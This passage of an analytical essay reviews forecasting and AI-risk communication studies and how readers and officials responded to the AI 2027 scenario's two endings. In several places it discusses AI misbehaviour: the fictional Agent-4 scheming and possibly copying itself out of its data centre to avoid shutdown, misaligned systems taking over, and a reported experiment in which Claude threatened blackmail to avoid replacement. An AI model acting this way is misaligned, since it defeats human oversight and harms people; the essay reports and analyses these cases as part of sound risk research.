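### Why the studies disagree about confidence

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one.

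Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence from *subjective uncertainty*, the range of outcomes a person thinks possible. The number and type of scenarios affected subjective uncertainty. Someone could therefore accept that the future might turn out in very different ways and still be more confident in a particular forecast. A survey that measured only the confidence of people who had read an AI scenario could miss a change in the range of outcomes they took seriously.

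Other experiments found that considering several scenarios made people less confident. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that participants in those studies had written their own scenarios, whereas researchers had supplied the scenarios in the studies where confidence rose. They suggest that people may find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. If so, published two-ending scenarios would be less likely to lower readers' confidence, because someone else wrote them. But the studies also differed in other ways, and in Newby-Clark and colleagues' own experiments, writing pessimistic scenarios did not make people's predictions less optimistic. That result doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because people can become less sure of a prediction without changing it.

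The effect of scenarios may also depend on what other information people have. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave participants past figures and a statistical model's forecast, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. According to Önkal's later presentation with Gönül and Goodwin, participants with scenarios made smaller changes to the model's forecast. This should make them more accurate if the model is good. The Bilkent students, who became less accurate, had no such forecast to start from. However, the scenarios in the 2013 experiment also made participants more confident.

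The same presentation describes a newer experiment in which 118 people each read either optimistic or pessimistic scenarios for 18 products and also saw a model's forecasts. This time, the strength of the wording affected individual forecasts. Each participant who had read optimistic scenarios then paired with one who had read pessimistic ones, and the pair agreed on a joint forecast. The effect of strong wording in one partner's scenarios depended on how strong the wording was in the other's. This suggests that the tone of each ending of an AI scenario could matter, particularly when people who have read different endings discuss them.

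Most of this research used students and short scenarios. Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgments, and all three had student participants. Business students predicting next week's phone sales have less reason to think hard than someone who spends an evening reading a scenario in which the world ends. A longer story might make readers consider both endings more carefully, or it might make the ending they already find convincing harder to doubt.

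### Whether a middle scenario helps

Adding a third scenario between the two extremes is an obvious remedy, but it may not make forecasts more accurate. Forecasters already usually present best, middle and worst cases, even though each may be unlikely, according to OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*. In a 1987 experiment described by Goodwin and colleagues, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with past sales figures. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

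Schnaars and Topol suggested that people may focus on one favoured scenario and discount the rest. The middle one is a likely choice because it looks like a sensible compromise. Goodwin and colleagues left it out of their experiment to draw attention to the extremes, so their results can't show whether a middle scenario would have helped. The greater confidence in the 1987 experiment also doesn't prove that people simply adopted the middle one. A better test would give some people two scenarios and others the same two plus a middle one, then compare their forecasts and the ranges they thought possible.

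In the Bilkent experiment, a middle scenario that predicted steady sales might well have improved the forecasts, because steady sales were the right answer. Nobody knows whether a middle outcome is the right forecast for AI. A plateau in AI progress is not more likely than disaster or success just because it falls between them. There are also many kinds of middle outcome, and an author who adds only one has to choose between, say, a plateau and rule by a few companies. Readers who take that scenario as the forecast would then be considering one possibility instead of two.

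Asking people to write their own scenarios might avoid this problem, since they can write more than two or three. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, trained forty Turkish students in a brainstorming technique and asked what might happen over the next six months if Turkey stopped admitting Syrian refugees. Each student wrote three to six scenarios. But these students had training and a specific question, and most people would find it harder to write even three distinct scenarios about superintelligence.

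### Choosing a policy instead of making a forecast

Scenarios may help people more with choosing a policy than with predicting a number. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with a very uncertain future. All participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of options, but the tool presented scenarios to one group and forecasts to the other. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which did well across the full range of uncertainties. The main reason seems to be that this group paid more attention to the worst futures.

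This differs from what the students did with their own assignments, perhaps because the fishery wasn't a personal project. It also suggests that a two-ending AI scenario could improve people's policy choices even if it made their forecasts worse, provided they asked how each policy would do in both endings. But the fishery strategies had to cope with a wide range of futures, and a policy that does acceptably in both endings of *AI 2027* could still fail if AI progress were slow or several companies stayed about equally advanced.

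## Experiments on stories about AI risk

No published experiment seems to have compared people who read an AI scenario with one ending to people who read it with two. Any claim about how a second ending affects readers therefore depends on studies that varied something else, such as the tone of an article or the topic of a headline.

The study closest in form to a two-ending AI scenario is about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of the year 2050, one after limited climate action and one after strong action. Some parents read about both futures in a dry policy report. Others read AI-written letters describing the same futures, in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child. The letters increased parents' empathy for future people. But support for a package of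 climate policies was almost the same in all three groups, and the letters had no detectable effect on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

The letters also made the good future seem less likely. This result was exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt that vividness always makes an ending seem more probable. If AI stories work the same way, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* might leave readers more pessimistic about success than a plain summary would.

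Everyone in the analysis had seen both futures, so the experiment can't show what adding a second one does. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Powdthavee and colleagues left out people who had not opened both futures, nearly a third of those who had passed the other checks. That left 659 readers of the report but only 515 and 480 readers of the two kinds of letter, who may have been unusually interested in the subject. Many visitors to the *AI 2027* website presumably also stop after one ending.

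### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested this claim. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, along with their opening lines. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

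The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But in the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Even after reading about extinction, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

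This is good evidence that extinction headlines don't crowd out worry about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence that readers of a two-ending story will keep middle outcomes in mind, because people rated harms already listed in the questionnaire. The students with pruned fault trees might also have rated a faulty ignition sensibly if someone had asked about it. A harder test would be to ask people who had just read the headlines an open question, such as what could go wrong with AI. Ratings also let people give two dangers nine out of ten, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose which to work on.

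Extinction warnings could still be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in the answer, but their advice is compatible with the headline experiments.

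### Risk estimates before and after

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people came and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

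The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which sounds like a bigger change than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle person moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. Those who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
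|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The experts were self-described, and the 20 per cent who lowered their estimates were two people. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. Some people may have changed their answers to please the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers' question did not include the assumption that follows.

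Survey respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". In the terms of *AI 2027*, they were estimating how dangerous the race branch is. Someone could answer 95 per cent and still expect governments to step in and everything to go well. The answers therefore provide no evidence about the even-odds reading, which depends on how likely people think government intervention is.

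Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5, even though Kestin spent much of the conversation on counterarguments. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, conflicting scenarios did not lower confidence either.

Reading can also change opinions in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI. The result on safety testing is less certain than the one on society, because the questions before and after the reading were different and everyone answered them in the same order. The later questions may have invited more pessimistic answers.

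The study mainly tested whether describing AI systems in human terms, such as by saying they think or decide, affects readers. It made little difference among another 718 people, who read neutral articles. Calling Agent-4 a schemer may therefore affect readers less than the events of the story do, though the neutral articles had no plot or villain.

### Stories about a reader's own life

People can accept that a risk is real and still feel it doesn't concern them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people write a story about their own lives after public policy has gone wrong. The tool uses facts that users give about themselves to set the scene, and suggests how to continue their sentences.

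The first of two experiments had 1,007 participants. One group used the tool to imagine waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. A second group read a fixed story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design, but the personal stories were about a cyberattack on satellites and the fixed story was a scenario from a NATO workshop.

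Personal stories made both issues feel closer to participants' lives than the fixed stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effects on policy views differed more. For satellite security, the gain over the fixed story was 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader of the fixed story above about 70 per cent of that group. For science funding, the gain was 0.16 standard deviations, and the personal story did not do significantly better than writing about something unrelated. Personalisation may not explain all of that gain, because the fixed story about funding described a success while the personal one described a failure.

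Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firm opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. If so, a story about AI would do little to change whether people like AI. It could change opinions more on an obscure question, such as what a company should do with a system it suspects of deceiving its testers.

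Some participants became absorbed in their own predicament. In the first experiment, 12.8 per cent of the substantive complaints were about focusing on a personal problem rather than on science funding as a policy. In the second, 16.7 per cent were that the story showed the disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how better policy could have prevented it. These are shares of the complaints, so the shares of all participants were lower. *AI 2027* is less likely to have this problem because it mostly follows companies, officials and AI systems, but that may also make it easier for readers to feel the story is not about them.

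Precise details had mixed effects. The 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints from participants. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". An exact month for superintelligence could likewise help one reader picture events and give another a reason to stop reading.

The date in a forecast may not matter much for policy. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang examined how 2,440 American adults responded to forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly affected their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

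### Describing AI as a race with China

The committee in *AI 2027* has to choose between slowing down and protecting its lead over China, and Americans seem to want both safety and the lead. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. 37 per cent answered 10 and 72 per cent answered at least 6, according to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025). But when pollsters asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to weigh the two aims against each other, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). The two results are compatible, because RAND did not ask what people would give up to stay ahead.

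Neither survey shows whether describing AI as a race makes people less willing to slow down. That would require asking similar people the same question with and without mentioning a race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment from before ChatGPT that tested arguments about an arms race, and concludes that a warning about the dangers of such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs. The committee's debate in *AI 2027* explains one such trade-off. If voters today resemble those in the April poll, explaining it might not make them less willing to support a slowdown.

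*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found across seven countries that people who see AI as very risky are more likely to support regulation. But this is a correlation, and Menon and Zhang's result suggests that making people more anxious does not always change the policies they want.

### The decision that gets the blame

After a disaster, people often imagine how it could have gone otherwise, which psychologists call *counterfactual thinking*. In a 1989 experiment by Gary Wells and Igor Gavanski, people read about a woman who is allergic to wine and dies because the dish her boss orders for her contains it. In one version, the boss had also considered a dish without wine. In the other, both dishes he considered contained wine. The boss acts the same way in both versions, but people thought his choice did more to cause her death when the alternative would have been safe.

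Nurit Tal-Or and colleagues (2004) applied this idea to persuasion in *Counterfactual Thinking as a Mechanism in Narrative Persuasion*, using videos in which an actor describes a serious car accident. They argued that a story can persuade people by showing how things might have gone differently, because this attributes responsibility to a particular action.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* plays the same role as the dish without wine, because it shows a different choice preventing the disaster. People who read both endings are therefore likely to see the committee's vote as a bigger cause of the disaster than people who read only the race ending. Those who read only the race ending might instead blame the spies who stole Agent-2, or the way OpenBrain trained its systems. Readers of both endings might also favour policies that influence whoever casts the vote, and overlook the later steps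 that have to go right to avoid the disaster.

Readers could reasonably call the vote a cause, but in the published slowdown ending, the steps needed to keep control of AI also succeed. If another version had the committee slow down and lose control of AI anyway, both choices would lead to the same outcome, and the vote should look less decisive. Nobody seems to have tested this on readers.

### Fear and a way out

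Frightening people can backfire if they see nothing they can do. In a model that communication researcher Kim Witte set out in the 1990s, people facing a serious threat try to reduce the danger if they believe they can deal with it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

A 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones showed how much a practical plan can matter. Yale students read either a gruesome or a milder booklet about the dangers of tetanus. About 3 per cent of those without a plan for getting vaccinated did so, compared with more than a quarter of those who also received a campus map and advice on fitting in a visit. The gruesome booklet worked no better than the milder one.

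The closest study on AI is a master's dissertation at Oxford by Johanna, who summarised it online in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* It divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risks, one read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce them, one read an article that moved from fear to hope, and a control group read none. The frightening article raised perceptions of risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9 per cent called existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

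All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences were not significant. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was instead highest after the frightening article, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to want a pause. Johanna urges caution about the results, and a commenter points out that with only one article for each tone, something besides emotion may have caused the differences.

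Adding a slowdown ending to the race ending could increase support for regulation, because readers see that control is possible, but reduce support for a pause, because they are less alarmed. Alternatively, the race ending could undermine the slowdown ending, which depends on readers believing that researchers can tell when an AI system is safe. People who read about catastrophe in Hou and colleagues' study appeared to lose faith in safety testing.

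Witte's model also separates the belief that a measure would work from the belief that one can take it oneself. The slowdown ending encourages the first belief, but only the committee gets to vote. An official or an AI company employee might see a step they could take. Most other readers get nothing like the students' campus map, so they might tell a pollster that they support regulation and then do nothing.

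Visitors to the *AI 2027* website are already asked to choose an ending, so an experiment there could test much of this cheaply. Some visitors could read the race ending, some the slowdown ending, some both, and some both plus a version in which the committee slows down and still fails. Each visitor could then say what else might happen, how much the vote mattered, and which policies they would support.

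## How readers and policymakers responded to AI 2027

Without such an experiment, the best evidence of how people understood *AI 2027* is what they wrote and said about it. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Few of them published a response, and those who did were mostly bloggers and AI researchers who already had opinions on the subject. Their responses can show that some readers understood the endings a certain way, but not how many did.

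### How people retold the endings

Even some careful readers reduced *AI 2027* to two outcomes more extreme than its actual endings. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarised the scenario as leading by 2030 to total annihilation or, from an American perspective, "utopia". He then discussed the race ending in great detail. In *LessDoom*, a blog post written the day after *AI 2027* came out, Sergey wrote that one branch leads to "abundance and democracy everywhere" and the other to everyone's death. Neither summary mentions the small committee that controls the AI systems at the end of the slowdown branch and might keep that power for good. However, both writers were summarising the scenario quickly before criticising it.

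Other people relayed only one ending. The *New York Times* published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), from the NESS, a sceptics' society in New England, opens by describing an AI explosion that ends in human extinction. One Chinese-language blogger left out the slowdown branch, while a video-maker on the Chinese site Bilibili covered that branch and told viewers to look up the race ending themselves. An article on two large Chinese news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, left out every reference to China. That also removed the committee's main reason for racing, because without a rival close behind, OpenBrain could take its time.

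Some of these versions reached very few people (the video had 105 views two weeks after publication), but the *New York Times* and the Chinese news sites have large audiences. Anyone who knew *AI 2027* only from a headline or a short article may not have known that it had two endings. A two-ending story could therefore affect public debate differently from how it affects its readers.

### Whether the endings were advocacy

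Sergey had clearly noticed the disclaimers in AI 2027 but expected most people to ignore them and treat the endings as "a serious policy endorsement". Sergey thought a document in which one set of choices brings abundance and the other kills everyone would look like advice whatever its preface said.

An early commenter, who had played in one of the authors' wargames and whose colleagues had done much of the work on the website, made a similar point more gently. The commenter believed the authors had not meant to push anyone, but thought the two endings came across as a rhetorical device for telling people to change course or face doom. The commenter thought a third scenario about some unrelated danger might have encouraged readers to work out what would happen next instead of picking a side.

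The suggested third scenario could, for example, have shown two companies with well-behaved AI systems fighting over who controls the government, rather than a compromise between the two endings. Readers could not easily place that on a scale from doom to success, so they might be less likely to adopt it as the sensible middle forecast.

Readers who took the endings as advice were partly right. AI 2027 favours the vote to slow down, but it does not endorse what follows, such as the forced sale of five companies' computing power or the American-led world government. Readers have to remember a disclaimer to know this, because the story presents these events as part of how humanity survives.

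### The missing Chinese victory

Sergey's main complaint was that neither ending shows the greatest downside of slowing down, which is that Chinese companies might win. Committee members make this argument before the vote, but neither ending proves them right. The race ending does show what happens if the fears about Agent-4 are justified. Sergey challenged the AI 2027 team to write a scenario in which America slows down and the fears about China are justified.

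A reader of Sergey's post disputed the premise, arguing that if America slowed down, China might have room to slow down too, and that Chinese leaders might not be very interested in racing. The reader added that a misaligned AI would kill everyone regardless of which country built it. The winner's nationality would matter only if the AI did what its makers wanted, and then only if China would use it worse than the United States would. The reader thought the chance of that was about even.

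Many others doubted that China would stay behind, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* answers them mostly with an argument about chips. Scott Alexander wrote or co-wrote it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*. In 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. *Why America Wins* assumes that China gathers most of its chips into one national project with 10 per cent of the world's total, while American chips stay divided among several companies, the largest project having 15 to 20 per cent. Under these assumptions, the United States has a lead of three to six months through 2028.

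They also considered whether China could make up the difference with more researchers. In their model, near-superintelligent AI systems make the pool of research talent 1,000 times larger, and each system is as productive as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A country with two to four times as many talented people would therefore gain very little.

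These figures help explain how OpenBrain can slow down without falling behind China. China's project uses two-thirds of the country's chips. If the United States also put two-thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have half of the world's total, five times as many as China's project. In the slowdown ending, the President's forced sale gives OpenBrain much of this advantage. The sale prevents a Chinese victory, but it also makes an American oligarchy more likely because it leaves one company and its overseers with enormous power.

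The reply makes a reasonable case that China would be behind in 2027, but it doesn't describe what would happen if America slowed down for longer than its lead. A few months of caution might use up a lead of three to six months, and two years certainly would. The authors also accept that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. By the time Lifland spoke to AXRP, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything had slipped two years since publication, to about 2030, and Lifland's was later still. Given those dates, a branch in which the slowdown outlasts America's lead deserved more attention than it had at publication, though Kokotajlo has since become more confident that AI research will be automated soon.

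### Readers who took it as a case for racing

One critic of *AI 2027* argued that readers generally took it as a warning about competition with China. The Chinese system is misaligned in both endings, and only the American one is ever aligned, so making AI safe can look like the same task as making sure America wins. The critic also thought the thriller plot, with its spies and stolen weights, distracted readers from the warning about safety. Some users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, also objected to what they saw as an anti-Chinese story, and a few suspected it was meant to influence American policy.

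The plot of AI 2027 doesn't really support racing. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind, and nearly everyone dies, Americans included. AI 2027 also expresses the hope, in a footnote, that what it depicts does not happen. However, a reader could accept this and still conclude that America must win while taking a little more care, which is roughly what happens in the slowdown ending.

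*Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's reply about China, could encourage that conclusion. It says the group worries most about misalignment and would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on rules. For people more interested in the arms race, it recommends much stricter enforcement of the limits on selling chips to China, arguing that small differences in enforcement could decide between "total American domination of the future" and total Chinese domination. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before its rival catches up. But a government could also use that lead to build superintelligence sooner, and the reply proposes no way to prevent this.

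### Doubts about the slowdown ending

Max Harms thought only the race ending was realistic. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Harms called the slowdown ending an "exercise in hope" that relies on wildly optimistic miracles, but approved of such exercises as long as the author labels them clearly.

One of the miracles is that Agent-4 lets itself be caught. Harms points out that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might vote to shut it down, so it would copy itself out of the data centre beforehand and prepare some kind of retaliation. Harms also doubts that political leaders would take misalignment seriously. They are used to managing people, and would probably ask for better supervision instead of a fundamentally different kind of AI. If the United States and China both stopped, people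 who wanted faster progress would take their models to other countries. Harms thinks that only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that one would be extremely hard to get.

The researcher Wei Dai similarly asked why Agent-4 does nothing when the company locks its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and offered several possible answers, which Kokotajlo and colleagues reproduce. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or the committee might make its decision where Agent-4 can't see it. An early escape would also have been very risky. But Kokotajlo suggested that if Agent-4 could have talked its way out, readers might find the slowdown ending less plausible, since the race ending already shows AI systems using politics and persuasion successfully.

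That concession is significant because a sufficiently capable Agent-4 could win whichever way the committee voted, so the vote may matter less than the website's layout suggests. AI 2027's published replies do not address Harms's similar criticism. Their summary of the essay lists eight disagreements, including one about humanoid robots, but omits the claim that the slowdown ending is unrealistic.

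Harms didn't conclude that disaster was certain. According to the essay, nobody associated with *AI 2027* thinks the chance of transformative AI within twenty years is above 95 per cent. Harms therefore wants people to push for slower progress and to prepare for a world that has to deal with climate change and geopolitics without a superintelligence's help. Neither ending includes this future. Someone can reject the slowdown ending as unrealistic and still think a much longer slowdown is worth working for.

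The first alternative scenario the authors discussed also falls outside both endings. Its author, Yitzi, imagined a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delaying the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The authors agreed that such shocks could happen, and that at least one might be likely even if each was unlikely by itself. If one happened, the committee might not have to vote in 2027.

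### Doubts about the race ending

Buterin objected to the way humanity dies in the race ending. By 2029, medicine has cured cancer and ageing, but a year later people seem to have no better protection against a biological weapon than they have today. He argues that if one AI becomes vastly more powerful, everyone else's tools should improve as well.

He roughly estimates that better ventilation and filters might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Telling people within hours that they are infected might cut it by another factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. The defences wouldn't have to work perfectly, because an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack with a good chance of failing.

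Buterin acknowledges that these defences work only if somebody other than the hostile AI controls them, the AI can't hack them all at once, and it hasn't persuaded people that they don't need protection. By mid-2030 in the race ending, Consensus-1 effectively runs everything, so the first condition fails. Lifland told AXRP that humanity's defeat is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned systems, and that the biological weapon is just one way it could happen. Buterin's argument therefore casts more doubt on the events that put a single AI in charge than on the final attack.

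Sergey questioned those earlier events. The takeover requires the most advanced AI systems to be copies of one another, with a shared memory that people can't read. It also requires that no rival company have a system of the same generation. If companies instead trained many different systems, some could watch the others and report signs of deception. Sergey and Buterin both expect several powerful systems to be safer than one.

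This disagreement changes the policy advice. Buterin still wants to slow AI down, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he supports alignment research and more openness from AI companies. But he opposes building one dominant AI and trusting it to be aligned, because nobody could resist it if it weren't. For the same reason, he regards racing to beat China as more dangerous, and he would rather spread defensive technology and AI widely. The slowdown ending does almost the opposite by merging most American computing power into one company. Someone who judged policies only by the two endings would probably support that merger, because humanity survives after it. The merger looks much riskier if they also consider a future in which several AI systems keep one another in check.

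Buterin's advice also has risks, because spreading powerful AI gives it to more people who might misuse it. Neither Buterin nor AI 2027 can settle this with a story. Buterin says his own arguments are speculative and that nobody should act as though they were nearly certain.

### What Vance said

US Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have said that he read *AI 2027*. He told Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* a few days earlier, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". AI was not the main subject of their conversation, which appeared on 21 May. RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) lists the topics as deportations, tariffs and Vance's faith.

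Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, and worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Sergey thought this branch, in which only America pauses, was missing. Vance didn't mention either ending in this exchange or say which one he found more believable.

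People disagreed about what the vice president's answer meant. The critic who thought *AI 2027* encouraged racing saw it as proof that the scenario had failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. Another reader replied that officials in Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade. This reader thought it was a great success that a vice president didn't immediately reject a pause.

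Vance's answer doesn't show whether the scenario changed his views, because nobody asked him the same question before he read it. His earlier public statements suggest that he was already concerned about falling behind. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario may have made him more open to a pause, made him more worried about China, or had no effect. His remarks about the scenario are good evidence that it reached a very powerful reader, but very weak evidence that it changed a policy.

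### A hearing in Congress

Five weeks after Vance's interview appeared, members of Congress discussed many of the same questions at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a report in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described the lawmakers' understanding of the risks as one that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

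Much of the committee's discussion resembled the plot of *AI 2027*, but the resemblance alone does not show that the scenario influenced it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the committee that extremely powerful AI could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and warned against letting an AI system that sometimes tries blackmail design its own successor. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said that the danger would begin when AI systems could build their successors. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI that the whole world would then have to deal with.

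But nobody who spoke at the hearing mentioned *AI 2027*, and the speakers had other sources for these ideas. Clark was describing Anthropic's own experiments, in which its model Claude had threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Two members asked about experiments of this kind. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, the only story about rogue AI that a member presented to the committee, and then said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe.

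The hearing's chairman, John Moolenaar, also presented two alternatives. He said the question was whether "freedom or digital tyranny" would shape the future, by which he meant American or Chinese leadership. *AI 2027* divides futures differently, since American leadership precedes both the ending in which humanity goes extinct and the one in which it survives. A legislator who thought only in Moolenaar's terms would overlook the possibility that America wins the race but loses control of its AI.

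Some witnesses separated these dangers. Beall described a race with China for commercial and military advantage, and a second race, of "humanity against time", to deal with superintelligence before it arrives. He wanted America to compete hard in the first, but he also proposed a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI systems, and a narrow dialogue with China if systems that people could lose control of seemed close. Beall's plan was meant to keep America's lead and deal with dangerous systems, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* has to choose between the two.

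The witnesses disagreed about whether safety would slow America down. When Representative Dusty Johnson asked about this, Clark answered that it had not done so yet, and that safer products would sell better, as cars with airbags do. Thomas Mahnken, who leads a defence research group, thought that too much emphasis on safety certainly could. He had warned earlier that America could fail if it let its fears slow its progress until China overtook it.

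Transformer didn't credit *AI 2027* with the change in Congress either. It pointed to recent articles about AI by Senator Chris Murphy and the former transport secretary Pete Buttigieg, which suggests a broader shift in opinion. It also noted that Congress seemed ready to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, a plan the Senate rejected soon afterwards. So politicians could be alarmed about advanced AI and still be far from agreeing on what to do.

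### Why the date drew so much attention

Much of the criticism of *AI 2027* was unrelated to its endings. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the date more than the authors had expected, partly because of the title. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median forecast. Kokotajlo had originally favoured the title "What 2027 Looks Like", and later thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

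The bets people offered also focused on timing. Kokotajlo and colleagues had invited sceptics to bet against them, but most of the offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They said they would be more interested in bets about what would happen *if* one did. They would have learned much more about the endings from such bets, because two people who agree that superintelligence will probably not arrive in 2027 can still disagree completely about whether a government could control it when it does.

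Overall, Lifland was pleased with the response, which was larger than he had expected. He thought many people had rightly concluded that advanced AI could arrive soon. He also suspected that people who became interested in AI safety through the scenario understood the danger more clearly than they otherwise would have. For readers who wanted to act, he wrote *What you can do about AI 2027*, a post with recommendations and a reading list.

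Lifland's main disappointment was that so few people built on the scenario. The authors had hoped that others would write their own versions, and some did, but he found them less exciting than expected. He still advises people new to forecasting to start by criticising somebody else's scenario or writing their own. Reviewers named futures they found missing, such as a Chinese victory or a world with several competing AI systems, but these mostly remained objections of a few paragraphs, while the two original endings had dates, characters and a plot.

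## Two-outcome reasoning in nuclear and climate policy

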